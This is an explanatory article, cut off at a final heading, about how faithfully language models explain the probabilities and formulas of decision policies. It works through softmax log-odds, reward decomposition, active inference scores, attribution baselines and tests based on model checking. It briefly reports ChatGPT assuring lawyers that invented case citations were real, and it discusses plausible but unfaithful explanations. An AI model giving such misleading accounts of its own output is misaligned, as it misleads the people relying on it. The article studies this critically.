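# How Faithfully Language Models Explain the Probabilities and Formulas of Decision Policies

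## Policies, explainers and what faithfulness means

A decision policy is a rule that gives the probability of each available action in each situation. Such policies control robots and play games, and some use a formula short enough to write on one line. People affected by a policy's actions often want them explained in words. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, can write these explanations. But the text is fluent whether or not it matches the policy's probabilities and formula, so a reader who has only the text cannot tell whether it does.

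Researchers study this problem by comparing a language model's explanation of a policy with the policy's probabilities and formulas. Their terms come from reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn by trial and error, and explainable AI, the study of how to make the output of complex models understandable to people.

### States, actions and policies

For a robot vacuum cleaner, a *state* is a complete description of its situation: its location, its battery charge and which rooms are still dusty. Its *actions* are to keep cleaning or return to its dock. A *reward* is a number that scores what happens, such as one point for each gram of dust collected and minus 50 points if the battery dies in the middle of the floor. The *return* is the sum of rewards over time. Designers often shrink later rewards with a discount factor, so that dust collected tonight counts for more than dust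 collected next week.

OpenAI's introductory guide *Part 1* defines a policy as the rule an agent uses to decide what to do. Some policies always pick the same action in the same state. Others involve chance and are usually written as π(a|s), the probability of action a in state s.

The *action value*, written Q(s,a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following a stated policy from then on. Suppose the battery is at 20 per cent. If the robot goes on cleaning, it will collect 6 more grams on average, with a one in ten chance of running flat, so the value of cleaning is 6 − 0.1 × 50 = 1. If it docks and recharges, it will collect 4 grams later in the evening, so the value of docking is 4. A value quoted without its policy is ambiguous because, as OpenAI sets out, the same action can have one value if the agent continues with its present policy and another if it follows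 the best possible policy afterwards.

A greedy choice takes the action with the highest value, so a greedy robot docks every time. A sampled choice draws an action at random according to the policy's probabilities, which are often computed from the values with the softmax function. Suppose the probabilities are 0.8 for docking and 0.2 for cleaning. The robot will then keep cleaning in this state about one time in five. When it does, the explanation "it kept cleaning because that was the better option" is wrong, because docking's value is three points higher. The formula explains why cleaning had a probability of 0.2, but only chance explains why the robot cleaned on that occasion.

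### Plausible, true, predictive, faithful

The *explainer* is the language model that writes the explanation. It may or may not be the system that made the decision. Suppose the owner of a cheaper vacuum cleaner asks an explainer why the machine returned to its dock at nine o'clock, and the answer is that the battery was low.

*Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation is to a reader, and most readers would readily accept this answer. The answer is also true of the environment, since the charge was down to 20 per cent and another half hour on the carpet would have been a risk. It is predictive too, because the robot starts at eight every evening with a full battery, so an owner who believes the answer will correctly expect the robot back at about nine tomorrow.

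*Faithfulness* is agreement between what an explanation gives as the source of a decision and what actually produced it. Attributing the cheaper robot's docking to its battery charge is unfaithful, because a clock is the only input to its policy. The policy gives docking a probability of 0 for the first 60 minutes and 0.98 at every minute after that. The battery charge is part of the state but not of the robot's *observation*, the portion of the state that reaches the policy. A *counterfactual test* changes one factor and measures whether the decision changes as the explanation implies. Here it shows the error, because the robot still goes home at nine when fitted with a battery twice the size.

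Researchers have argued for some years that plausibility and faithfulness should be kept separate. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticized many language-processing papers for conflating the two, often without saying which they were measuring. They illustrated the danger with a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that does not reflect how the model reached it. They also argued that human ratings of an explanation cannot measure its faithfulness, because a person able to judge that would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

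A faithful explanation is easily confused with one that is true of the environment. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes the researcher Camburu's definition, under which faithfulness concerns the model's decision-making process, while a correct argument for solving the task is independent of that process. The difference is clearest when the decision is bad. If a robot docks with a full battery while the floor is still dirty, something caused it to dock, but a sound argument about how to clean floors will not include that cause. For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out scoring faithfulness against the answers that people consider correct.

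Prediction is the property researchers disagree about. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) use it as the test of faithfulness. Someone who has read a faithful explanation should be better at predicting the model's answers to similar questions. This test is attractive because it doesn't require examining the model's internals, but the result depends on which similar questions the experimenter picks. On ordinary evenings the battery drains as the hour gets later, so the battery explanation would pass a test that used only ordinary evenings but fail one that included the larger battery. Mayne and colleagues also point out that if a model samples its answers at random, even a perfect explanation will leave some of them unpredicted.

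*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) names the weaker and the stronger standard for policies that write out a reasoning trace before they act. Observers can assess the weaker standard, *behavioural* faithfulness, from the traces alone. The stronger standard, *mechanistic* faithfulness, requires that the steps of the trace cause the action. Establishing this takes an intervention, such as replacing "lane keeping" with "turn right" in a driving policy's trace and observing what the vehicle does.

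### What the explainer has to go on

How anyone can check an explanation depends on what the explainer had in front of it, and on what the experimenter knows.

An explainer has the least information when it sees only behaviour, a list of states and the actions that followed. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a simulated search and rescue task. An engineer robot, whose job is to clear rubble, moves east. It would make this move whether its policy were to explore every room before clearing anything or to clear rubble as soon as it found some, so the move alone does not show which policy it is following. Zhang and colleagues therefore fit a *surrogate*, a simpler model that imitates the policy, in their case a decision tree. They then give the language model the chain of rules that the tree applied at that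 point. Most rules in the exploring robot's chain check whether rooms remain unexplored, while the other robot's rules check for rubble, which gives the explainer a way to distinguish the two policies.

The tree is still a copy made from the outside. Jacovi and Goldberg use the term *fidelity* for how well such a copy reproduces the original's decisions. They observe that using fidelity to test faithfulness assumes that two models make the same predictions only if they reason the same way. This assumption can fail in the vacuum cleaner example, where a tree that splits on battery charge would match the clock-driven robot evening after evening. To get ground truth, Zhang and colleagues ran agents with hand-written policies, whose beliefs and intents they could look up, and used a program to generate the correct explanations. This works well for agents that experimenters build for the purpose.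 When someone else has trained the agent and its workings are closed, experimenters can only check predictions of what it will do next.

Faithfulness is much easier to check when the explainer receives the policy's numbers: the probability of each action, the action values, and perhaps the separate terms that add up to each score. This record is then the ground truth. *Grounding* means tying each claim in an explanation to a recorded quantity of the policy, so that a checker can go through the text claim by claim. A *fabrication*, which many papers call a hallucination, is a claim that nothing in the policy or the supplied record supports. Given the record of the clock-driven robot, "it docked because the battery was low" is a fabrication, even though the battery was low. If a neural network produced the action values, the record shows that docking scored 4 and cleaning scored 1, but not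 how the network arrived at the 4. An explanation can therefore be faithful to the numbers without explaining how the network produced them.

Explanations are hardest to check when a model explains its own decision, because the explainer and the policy are one system and usually nobody has a readable record of what it computed. Mayne and colleagues accept that ground-truth explanations are not observable in practice. Experimenters can instead change the input and see whether the decision changes as the explanation implies, intervene on the model's internal workings, or train a known decision rule into the model beforehand.

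The most common way to test faithfulness is to change the input. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) lists reasons to distrust this method. A model can answer the same question differently on different runs. Removing a comma can change an answer, so a changed decision does not necessarily show that the altered factor mattered. A model may still predict a text's sentiment after the experimenter deletes every word that carries sentiment, because it falls back on what it learnt in training. Asking for an explanation can also change the decision. Such tests can still be useful, but a single run with one altered word proves little.

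### Sarkar's argument against self-explanation

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that self-explanation cannot work at all. When a user asks a model to explain an output, the model generates the explanation as it does any other text, word by word to suit the request. A real explanation of the mechanism would have to refer to the training data, parameters or internal activations that produced the output. If the model has no access to that information while it writes the explanation, the explanation cannot reflect it.

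Asking for both at once does not help. In a prompt such as "What is the capital of France? Explain your answer.", the request for an explanation may affect the answer, and may even improve it, but on this argument the part of the reply that looks like an explanation is still ordinary output. Sarkar proposes the name *exoplanations* for such statements, because they stand outside the process they appear to describe. He contrasts them with *mechanismal explanations*, which methods such as LIME and SHAP derive from the model itself. (Both produce *attributions*, numbers that credit each input feature with part of a model's output.)

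His main example of the harm is the New York lawyers who filed a brief with invented citations. They had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that they were. Strictly, that reply was a false claim about the cases more than a false account of how the model had produced the citations, but it shows how readily people treat a model's remarks about its own output as better evidence than the output.

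The argument depends on whether a model has some usable access to what produced its answer, which is an empirical question that later experiments test. Mayne and colleagues report that models' own explanations predict their behaviour slightly better than other models' explanations do. The argument also has little force against an explainer that receives a policy's numbers in its prompt, because the explainer then has the relevant information, though it remains uncertain whether its text keeps to that information. Sarkar himself counts "grounded utterances", which a separate, deterministic mechanism generates about a model's output, as true explanations.

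### How faithful is faithful enough

Jacovi and Goldberg call for measuring faithfulness by degree instead of requiring it to be perfect, so that researchers can describe a method as faithful enough to be useful. An explanation approximates the reasoning it describes, so it loses information, and anyone who looks for inputs where the two differ can expect to find some. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering, or only for one region of inputs or a single decision.

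Other writers start from how people use explanations. Sarkar concedes that people mostly need support for a decision. Someone whose software has written a spreadsheet formula wants to know what the formula does, and an account of the language model's mechanism would only distract them. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest treating self-explanations as arguments to weigh. A doctor, for example, might get the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and then decide alone. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, describes a pragmatic view of this kind, in which a rationale counts as an explanation if it helps a user understand, contest or act on a decision. A related defence is that people also give selective reasons after the fact.

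Wang argues that a model of human choices can be useful without explaining them, and the same reasoning applies to policies. A system that predicts a choice correctly and adds a persuasive rationale will score well on accuracy and plausibility, even if it has not identified why the choice occurred. Psychologists treat the reasons people give as data that need checking, so comparing language models to people does not exempt the models' explanations from checking.

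Jacovi and Goldberg make the same point with a hypothetical system that highlights words in a text as the supposed grounds for its output. It highlights random content words when the output is right and random punctuation marks when the output is wrong. Users soon do better at their task because highlighted punctuation warns them of errors, yet none of the highlights show the real grounds for the output. The follow-up paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), goes further and calls the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue.

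The two views differ less than they seem to. Herrewijnen and colleagues grant that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, and they present usefulness as a complement to faithfulness. How much faithfulness a user needs probably depends on whether they plan to change anything. The battery explanation is good enough for an owner who only wants to know when the vacuum cleaner will be back, but an owner who buys a bigger battery because of it has wasted the money.

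Some of this dispute does not apply to a policy with a known formula. The claim that every explanation must lose information concerns models whose reasoning nobody can write down. A short formula can be stated completely in words, and if the explainer leaves out a term, a checker can identify it and give its size. Whether an explanation is "faithful enough" then depends on which quantities it has to get right, and how closely. The remaining question is when explanations match the policy's numbers, which experiments can test.

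## What a policy's probabilities and formula determine

A softmax policy turns action values into probabilities by a formula short enough to check by hand. It divides each value by the temperature τ, takes the exponential, and scales the results so that they add up to 1:

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s,b)/τ)

At a low temperature nearly all the probability goes to the action with the highest value. At a high temperature the actions become almost equally likely. The sum in the denominator runs over every available action, so the probability of one action depends on the values of all the others. The ratio of two probabilities is simpler, because both have the same denominator and it cancels. Taking the natural logarithm of the ratio leaves

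ln [π(a|s) / π(b|s)] = (Q(s,a) − Q(s,b)) / τ

The left-hand side is the *log-odds* of action a over action b. It is zero when the two are equally likely and positive when a is more likely.

Designers often build a reward from several parts, such as points for progress and penalties for danger. The action value then splits into the same parts, written Q_c(s,a) for part c, and the log-odds split into one term for each:

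ln [π(a|s) / π(b|s)] = Σ_c (Q_c(s,a) − Q_c(s,b)) / τ

Each term has a sign and a size, and the terms sum exactly to the log-odds. We can therefore check an explanation of why the policy favoured one action over another against specific numbers.

### What an explainer can say about an overtaking car

An automated car is stuck behind a slow lorry. It can overtake, follow or stop, and its reward has parts for progress, safety and energy. The temperature is 0.5.

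| Action | Progress | Safety | Energy | Total value | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtake | 3.0 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 | 0.55 |
| Follow | 1.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.37 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 |

Dividing the totals by 0.5 gives 2.0, 1.6 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 4.95 and 1, which add up to 13.34. Dividing each exponential by that sum gives the probabilities in the last column. The log-odds between two rows equal the difference between their totals, divided by 0.5.

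| Comparison | Progress | Safety | Energy | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtake over follow | +3.6 | −2.6 | −0.6 | +0.4 |
| Overtake over stop | +6.0 | −3.0 | −1.0 | +2.0 |
| Follow over stop | +2.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | +1.6 |

Suppose the car overtakes and an explainer writes that it did so because overtaking was safer. This contradicts the formula, because the safety term counts against overtaking in both comparisons that involve it. Deleting the safety term from every action's value raises the probability of overtaking from 0.55 to 0.95. The explanation "It overtook because the progress it would make outweighed the danger and the extra energy" agrees with all three terms.

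The statement "Overtaking was clearly the best option" correctly ranks overtaking first but overstates how strongly the policy favoured it. Log-odds of 0.4 mean that overtaking was about one and a half times as likely as following, and in this state the car does something other than overtake 45 per cent of the time. Whether "clearly" is accurate also depends on the temperature. With the same action values and τ at 0.05, overtaking would have a probability of 0.98. An explainer that receives the action values without the temperature cannot determine how strongly the policy favoured the action.

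This car samples its actions, so its choice depends on chance as well as on the margin of 0.2, just as the robot's choice to keep cleaning depended partly on chance. If the car always took the action with the highest value, the margin alone would explain its choice.

Chance matters more when the action is unlikely. The car stops on about one visit in thirteen. The totals favour both overtaking and following over stopping, although safety favours stopping by 3.0 against overtaking and 0.4 against following. "It stopped for safety" is therefore plausible and gets the direction of safety's effect right, but it omits that the other terms outweigh safety. A faithful explanation would include three facts: stopping was the least likely action, safety made it more likely than it would otherwise have been, and the random draw happened to pick it.

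Whether an explanation is true also depends on which alternative the action is compared with. If the car follows the lorry, "because following was safer" is true compared with overtaking but false compared with stopping. People who ask why something happened rarely state the comparison they have in mind, so an explainer has to choose one and should say which.

The exact split applies to log-odds, not to probabilities. Deleting progress from the values lowers the probability of overtaking from 0.55 to 0.01, while deleting safety raises it to 0.95 and deleting energy raises it to 0.71. Measured this way, the contributions are +0.54 for progress, −0.39 for safety and −0.15 for energy, which add up to roughly zero. But if all the values were equal, the probability would be one in three, so the three parts together raise it by 0.22. "Safety lowered the probability of overtaking by 39 percentage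 points" therefore correctly describes the effect of deleting safety, but the 39 points aren't safety's share of the total change.

An explainer that receives only the probabilities can say even less. Adding 5 to every action value doesn't change the probabilities, and neither does doubling both the values and the temperature. The explainer can correctly report how likely each action was from probabilities of 0.55, 0.37 and 0.07, but any reason it adds comes from something other than those probabilities.

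The same cancellation makes large numbers misleading. If the car also earned 5 points for staying on the road, whichever action it took, those points would be the largest entry in the record but would have no effect on the choice. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with an agent whose value has three components, one of them large but nearly equal across the actions. The paper proposes measuring a component's *influence* by how far the chosen action moves when the component is removed, and the large component scores low on this measure. An explainer that picks out the largest number in a table of action values will get such cases wrong, because the choice depends on the differences between actions.

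### Reward decomposition

*Reward decomposition* explains an agent's choices by splitting its value by type of reward. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019) developed it in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* for agents that always take the action with the highest value. They started from the problem that a single total value doesn't show why an agent made a choice, such as whether an agent in a racing game swerved to head for the goal or to avoid an obstacle.

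Their *reward-difference explanation* lists the difference between two actions for each reward type. For overtaking versus following, the differences are +1.8 for progress, −1.3 for safety and −0.3 for energy. Dividing these numbers by the temperature gives the log-odds terms above, so the same list also works for a softmax policy.

The list becomes hard to read when there are many reward types. The reward for an agent that played the video game Dota 2 had more than ten. For such cases Juozapaitis and colleagues define a *minimal sufficient explanation*, which keeps only the reasons needed to establish that one action beat the other. It takes two steps:

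- Add up everything that counts against the preferred action, here 1.3 + 0.3 = 1.6. Then find the smallest set of advantages whose sum is greater. Progress is enough by itself, at 1.8.
- Drop the smallest advantage from that set and find the smallest set of disadvantages that outweighs what remains. This shows that every advantage in the set was necessary. Here nothing remains after progress is dropped, so one disadvantage is enough, and the rule for breaking ties selects the larger one, safety.

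The result is "progress, despite safety", a fair short answer that gives the order of the two actions but not the odds. The order is all that matters when an agent always takes the best action. But a reader who saw only +1.8 and −1.3 would calculate an advantage of 0.5 and conclude that overtaking was 2.7 times as likely as following, when the true figure is 1.5. For a policy that samples, the explainer has to include the total or keep the full list.

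*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) documents later work by other researchers that combines these explanations with further methods. The breakdowns have also revealed unexpected reasons for agents' choices. Juozapaitis and colleagues trained an agent to land a simulated spacecraft, with a penalty of 100 points for crashing. The penalty hardly affected the agent's choices near the landing pad, where one would expect it to matter most. *Shaping rewards* decided those choices. These are small extra rewards that designers add to guide learning, here for low speed and closeness to the pad. "It fired the engine to avoid crashing" would be a plausible explanation, but the crash penalty did not decide the choice.

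### One policy for all the parts

Adding up the parts is valid only if each part is a forecast about the same future behaviour. MacGlashan and colleagues show in general that if the reward is a weighted sum of components, then the value of an action under a policy is the sum of its component values under that policy, with the same weights. This follows because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The components can be as complicated as the designer likes.

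The result fails if each part assumes a different policy. Suppose two prizes worth 10 points each lie on opposite sides of a junction, with time to reach only one. The best policy for the left-hand prize alone has a value of 10 at the junction, and so does the best policy for the right-hand prize alone. These values add up to 20, but no single policy can collect more than 10 points.

An earlier learning method called HRA (hybrid reward architecture) adds up values in this way. Juozapaitis and colleagues tested it on a small grid containing cliffs, a monster, gold bars and treasure. In the cell directly below the treasure, the trained agent should have gone up, but it moved right into the wall and stayed there until the episode ended. The component values showed that the gold component credited every move except up with gold that the actual agent never went to collect. It did so because collecting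 the treasure ends the episode, while any other move leaves the gold within reach of an agent pursuing only gold.

In this failure, the component values did cause the agent to move into the wall, so the explanation "moving right had the highest total because of its gold component" is faithful. However, "it moved right because it was going to collect the gold" is false, since the agent was not going to collect it. Reading a component value as expected reward assumes that the value describes the policy the agent actually follows.

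Juozapaitis and colleagues changed the update rule to make that assumption hold. At each step of learning, their method finds the action with the highest total value in the next state, then updates every component as though the agent will take that action, so all the components are based on the same behaviour. They proved that the components converge to the correct values for the best policy when the values are stored in a table. The grid was small enough to compute the true component values. The neural-network version of their method came very close to these, while HRA stayed far off.

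They also tested a method that learns the values of the agent as it explores, including its random moves. They object to this method because designers usually turn exploration off at deployment. That objection wouldn't apply to the overtaking car, which still samples its actions after deployment. Its components should therefore describe a future in which it continues to do so.

Soft actor-critic, a common training method, gives the agent a bonus reward for keeping its choices unpredictable, to stop it from settling on one behaviour too early. When MacGlashan and colleagues split such an agent's value into components, they had to add one for this bonus. If an explainer listed only the task's rewards, its terms would not add up to the total value.

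Holding the policy fixed also limits what deleting a component shows. The figure of 0.95 for overtaking without the safety component assumes that the car drives as before after passing the lorry. A car trained without any safety reward would drive differently afterwards, so its values for progress would change too. MacGlashan and colleagues define influence by comparing fully optimal policies with and without a component, but in practice they approximate this by changing one decision and leaving the component values alone. The approximation is enough to support the claim that safety lowered the chance of overtaking here, but the claim that a car trained without a safety reward would overtake requires retraining the car.

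*Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football* (2026) has the same limit. It splits each action's value into expected future amounts of tactically meaningful features and a set of weights for those features. An analyst can change the weights afterwards and see which actions move up the ranking. But the expected amounts still describe play as it occurred in the data, so the new ranking shows what a different choice would be worth if everyone then played as they usually do.

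### When one score has several breakdowns

The same action value can be correctly broken down in more than one way, because each breakdown groups the same expected rewards differently. In the car example, someone could merge progress and energy into a single part called efficiency, with a term of +3.0 for overtaking over following, but this would hide the energy penalty. An action value can also be split by time. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) presents a method that shows when an agent expects each reward and its type. Language models can put either kind of breakdown into words, as in *TalkToAgent* (2025).

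A harder case is *active inference*, a theory of action in which an agent holds a probabilistic model of the world, updates it by Bayes' rule and acts on its forecasts. For each plan, meaning a sequence of future actions (called a policy in the active inference literature), the agent computes a score called *expected free energy*, written G, where lower is better. *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (van Oostrum, Langer and Ay, 2024) describes how the agent samples a plan with probability proportional to exp(−G) and carries out the first action. The log-odds of two plans are the difference between their scores, just as for a softmax policy with a temperature of 1.

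Van Oostrum and colleagues give two formulas for G and prove them equal:

G = − information gain − utility

G = risk + ambiguity

*Information gain* is the average amount by which the agent expects new observations to change its beliefs about the state. The agent's preferences are a probability distribution that gives high probabilities to the observations it wants. *Utility* is the average log probability that this distribution assigns to the observations the agent expects. *Risk* measures how far the expected observations are from the preferred ones, and *ambiguity* is the uncertainty about the observation that would remain if the agent knew the state.

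A small case shows the two formulas agreeing. A plan leads to a place that is equally likely to be in either of two states, good or bad. The agent's sensor identifies the state correctly 98 per cent of the time, and its preferences are 0.84 for the good reading and 0.16 for the bad one. With natural logarithms, rounded to three places:

- The agent expects each reading with probability 0.5. The *entropy* of this forecast, a standard measure of uncertainty, is ln 2 = 0.693.
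- Ambiguity is −0.98 ln 0.98 − 0.02 ln 0.02 = 0.098.
- Information gain is 0.693 − 0.098 = 0.595.
- Utility is 0.5 ln 0.84 + 0.5 ln 0.16 = −1.003.
- Risk is 0.5 ln (0.5/0.84) + 0.5 ln (0.5/0.16) = 0.310.

So G = −0.595 + 1.003 = 0.408 by one formula and 0.310 + 0.098 = 0.408 by the other.

The two formulas are algebraically equivalent. Information gain equals the entropy of the expected observations minus the ambiguity, an identity that *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (Wei, 2024) also uses. Risk equals minus the utility, minus that same entropy, so adding risk to ambiguity gives minus utility minus information gain. The formulas differ only in whether they count the entropy, 0.693, towards information gain or subtract it from risk.

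This matters when someone asks why the agent preferred one plan to another. Suppose a different plan leads to a place the agent already knows is in the good state, with the same sensor.

| Quantity | Uncertain place | Known place |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 0.595 | 0 |
| Utility | −1.003 | −0.208 |
| Risk | 0.310 | 0.109 |
| Ambiguity | 0.098 | 0.098 |
| Expected free energy G | 0.408 | 0.208 |

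If these are the only plans, the agent picks the known place with probability 0.55. In terms of information gain and utility, it gave up 0.595 in information gain for a larger gain in the utility of what it expected to observe. In terms of risk and ambiguity, it chose the less risky place and gave up nothing. Both accounts add up exactly, but only the first has a term for the sacrificed information.

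No test that changes the agent's situation can distinguish between the accounts, because the two formulas give the same probabilities in every situation. Deleting terms can't either, because the result depends on which breakdown the experimenter starts from. Deleting information gain raises the probability of the known place from 0.55 to 0.69, whereas deleting ambiguity changes nothing, since ambiguity is equal for both plans. An explainer can still be faithful if it states which breakdown it is using and keeps to it. A checker has to use the same breakdown, or it will mark true statements as fabrications.

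*Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) presents several ways to break down the score and describes the split into risk and ambiguity as perhaps the most intuitive. In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2024) compare four formulas, including one in which risk concerns preferred states rather than preferred observations. They found a single definition that yields all four, but it has no known justification and restricts which preferences the agent can have. A justified definition yields only two. The equality in the worked example holds for any preferences over observations, but an explainer that takes "risk" from one paper and its numbers from another may be describing a different formula.

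Wei compares such agents with ordinary reinforcement learning agents and finds that the latter can seek information without having a term for it. When an agent can't observe the full state, the policy that maximizes expected reward gathers information because knowing more leads to better choices later. It can therefore be faithful to say that a reinforcement learning agent looked first because looking would increase its expected reward, but saying that it looked first because it values information describes a term that only the active inference agent has.

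Sampling complicates these explanations as well. Van Oostrum and colleagues work through a T-shaped maze with a reward in one arm and a cue elsewhere that shows which arm it is. Adding up the probabilities of all the plans that begin with each move gives about 0.30 for visiting the cue, 0.27 for each arm and 0.15 for staying in the centre. Wanting to find the reward's location explains why the cue is the most likely first move, but not why the agent does something else first on more than two-thirds of runs, or why it prefers the cue only slightly to either arm.

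### Policies with no terms to report

Many policies are neural networks that take camera images or sensor readings as input and output one number per action, which a softmax then turns into probabilities. The difference between two of these numbers is still the log-odds between the two actions, so a checker can catch an explanation that misstates how likely an action was. But these networks have no list of named parts. Attributions can supply one by dividing the output among the input features, though the division depends on what the output is compared with.

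*Integrated gradients*, a widely used method, shows why. It follows a straight line from a reference input, called the *baseline*, to the actual input and adds up how much each feature changes the output along the way. These attributions sum to the difference between the outputs at the actual input and at the baseline. They explain only that difference, which depends on the choice of baseline.

Sarpong and Commey (2026) demonstrate this in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* with a model that multiplies two features, both equal to 1. The features could represent an obstacle ahead and the car's speed, and the output could be the car's score for braking. If the baseline is an empty road and a stationary car, each feature gets a credit of one half. If the baseline is the same obstacle and a stationary car, speed gets all the credit and the obstacle gets none. "It braked because of the obstacle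 and its speed equally" and "it braked entirely because of its speed" are therefore both correct for the same network at the same moment, but neither means much until the baseline is stated.

Sarpong and Commey conclude from this and similar cases that no attribution method is free of assumptions. They cite an earlier comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two methods' explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) warns, based on tests on a simulated weather-like system, that a feature may look important only because its value lies furthest from the baseline.

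Researchers have tried to make the choice less arbitrary, such as by averaging over many baselines drawn from real data. *FRInGe* (2026) reviews these attempts and proposes defining the reference point by the model's predictions instead of an input. These methods depend less on any single baseline but still need a reference, so anyone who uses them to explain a model still has to state which reference they used.

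Attributions can also explain the wrong quantity. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) separates an agent's behaviour from predictions of how well it will do. In its example, a vehicle follows road signs that show the direction and distance to its destination. The distance helps predict the journey time, but the vehicle uses the direction to decide where to turn. Attributing the action value would credit the distance, and a sentence based on that attribution would be wrong about why the vehicle turned.

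Beechey and colleagues explain behaviour by dividing up the action probability itself. They use *Shapley values*, a method from game theory that adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change each one makes. For the overtaking car's three reward parts, the method gives +0.63 for progress, −0.30 for safety and −0.11 for energy. These add up to the probability's rise of 0.22 from one in three, unlike the effects of deleting one part at a time.

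The method depends on what the policy would do if some features were unknown, which the policy itself doesn't specify. Beechey and colleagues describe two vehicles that both turn right with certainty when they can read the whole sign. One uses only the direction and guesses if it can't see it. The other turns right if it sees either the direction "right" or a distance of 10 miles. For the first vehicle, direction gets a credit of 0.5 and distance gets none. For the second, each gets 0.25. Both vehicles have the same recorded probabilities at the junction, so those probabilities alone could not support either explanation.

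Beechey and colleagues mostly handle unknown features by averaging the policy's probabilities over the states that it visits and that match the known features. When features are correlated, this can give credit to one that the policy ignores. Suppose the network of the clock-driven vacuum cleaner also received a battery reading but ignored it. The charge falls in step with the hour, so knowing either reveals the other, and the battery would get half the credit for the robot's return to its dock. Drawing the unknown features independently of the known ones would correctly give the battery no credit. But this means running the network on situations that never occur, such as nine o'clock with a full battery, and its output there may have little to do with how it behaves in use.

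## Tests against exact answers computed from the decision problem

Some decision problems are small enough to write down completely, with every state, action and the probability of every outcome. A program can then compute which action is best or whether the goal is still within reach. Experimenters can check a language model's claims against those answers instead of asking people, or another model, to judge them. In *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, Gross and Spieker (2026) built such a test for language models that explain policies.

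### Probabilistic model checking

A *probabilistic model checker* is a program that takes a formal description of a decision problem and a property, such as "the agent eventually reaches the goal", and computes the exact probability that the property holds. In the usual workflow, described in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025), someone writes the problem in a modelling language such as PRISM, then passes it and the property to a checker such as Storm, which Gross and Spieker use. The checker takes every state into account, whereas simulations would only estimate the probability.

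For each state the checker computes V(s), the highest probability of success that any policy could achieve from there. It also computes a value for each action:

Q(s,a) = Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

Here P(s′|s,a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and V(s) is the largest of the action values in s. The formula gives the usual undiscounted action value for an agent that earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise, and that acts optimally after its first action. A second run computes the *danger* D(s), the lowest probability of ending up in an unsafe state that any policy could achieve.

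Gross and Spieker argue that any explanation of a decision breaks down into claims about the environment, and they test these claims with ten types of query. *ACPBench* (2024) had already tested language models on related questions about planning problems, such as what an agent can still reach, but Gross and Spieker use such questions to test explainers.

| Query | Reference answer | Example of a claim that depends on it |
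|---|---|---|
| How likely is success from this state? | V(s) | "It was almost sure to get there" |
| Is this state a bottleneck? | Yes, if trapping the agent there makes success impossible from the start | "It had to come this way" |
| Which action is best? | Any action with the highest Q | "It took the best option" |
| Which action is worst? | Any action with the lowest Q | "It avoided the most damaging move" |
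| How do all the actions rank? | The order of their Q values | "Waiting was its second choice" |
| Does this set of states contain a bottleneck? | Yes, if any of them is one | "It could have avoided all these rooms" |
| Does this set contain a dead end? | Yes, if V(s) = 0 for any of them | "It could still have won from any of these" |
| Which of two states is more promising? | The one with the higher V | "It moved to a stronger position" |
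| Which of two states is safer? | The one with the lower D | "It moved out of danger" |
| Which of two states is the bottleneck? | The one every successful run passes through | "The bridge was the only way across" |

### A ranking query from prompt to verdict

Gross and Spieker's sample prompt for the ranking query describes the language model as an agent in a 5×5 grid that must reach the exit at (4,4) and avoid a trap at (2,3). The agent is at (1,3) and can move up, down, left or right. The model has to rank these actions in a fixed format that a program can read. The sample reply is right, down, up, left.

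The paper doesn't list the reference values for this state, but a few assumptions are enough to work them out. Suppose the coordinates give the row and then the column, counting from the top left, so the trap is directly below the agent. Suppose a move goes the intended way with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. Walking into a wall leaves the agent where it is, falling into the trap ends the run, and there is no time limit.

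An agent next to the trap can always move directly away from it, and any slip will then carry it sideways, past the trap. A careful agent can therefore reach the exit with certainty from any square except the trap, which gives these action values:

- Moving up can't lead into the trap, so its value is 1.
- Moving left or right slips down into the trap with probability 0.1, so each has a value of 0.9.
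- Moving down leads into the trap with probability 0.8, so its value is 0.2.

The correct ranking is up first, then left and right in either order, then down. The sample reply fails because it ranks down second. If the coordinates give the column first, the trap is to the agent's right, and the reply's error is worse because its first choice is to step into the trap.

The correct answer is also hard to guess. Up leads away from the exit and ranks first only because detours carry no penalty when there is no time limit. The sample prompt doesn't mention slipping, and without slipping, up, left and right would tie for first place, so a model can't work out from this prompt that up is better than the other two. Gross and Spieker acknowledge that rewording an environment's description can change the scores.

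### Seven environments, three models

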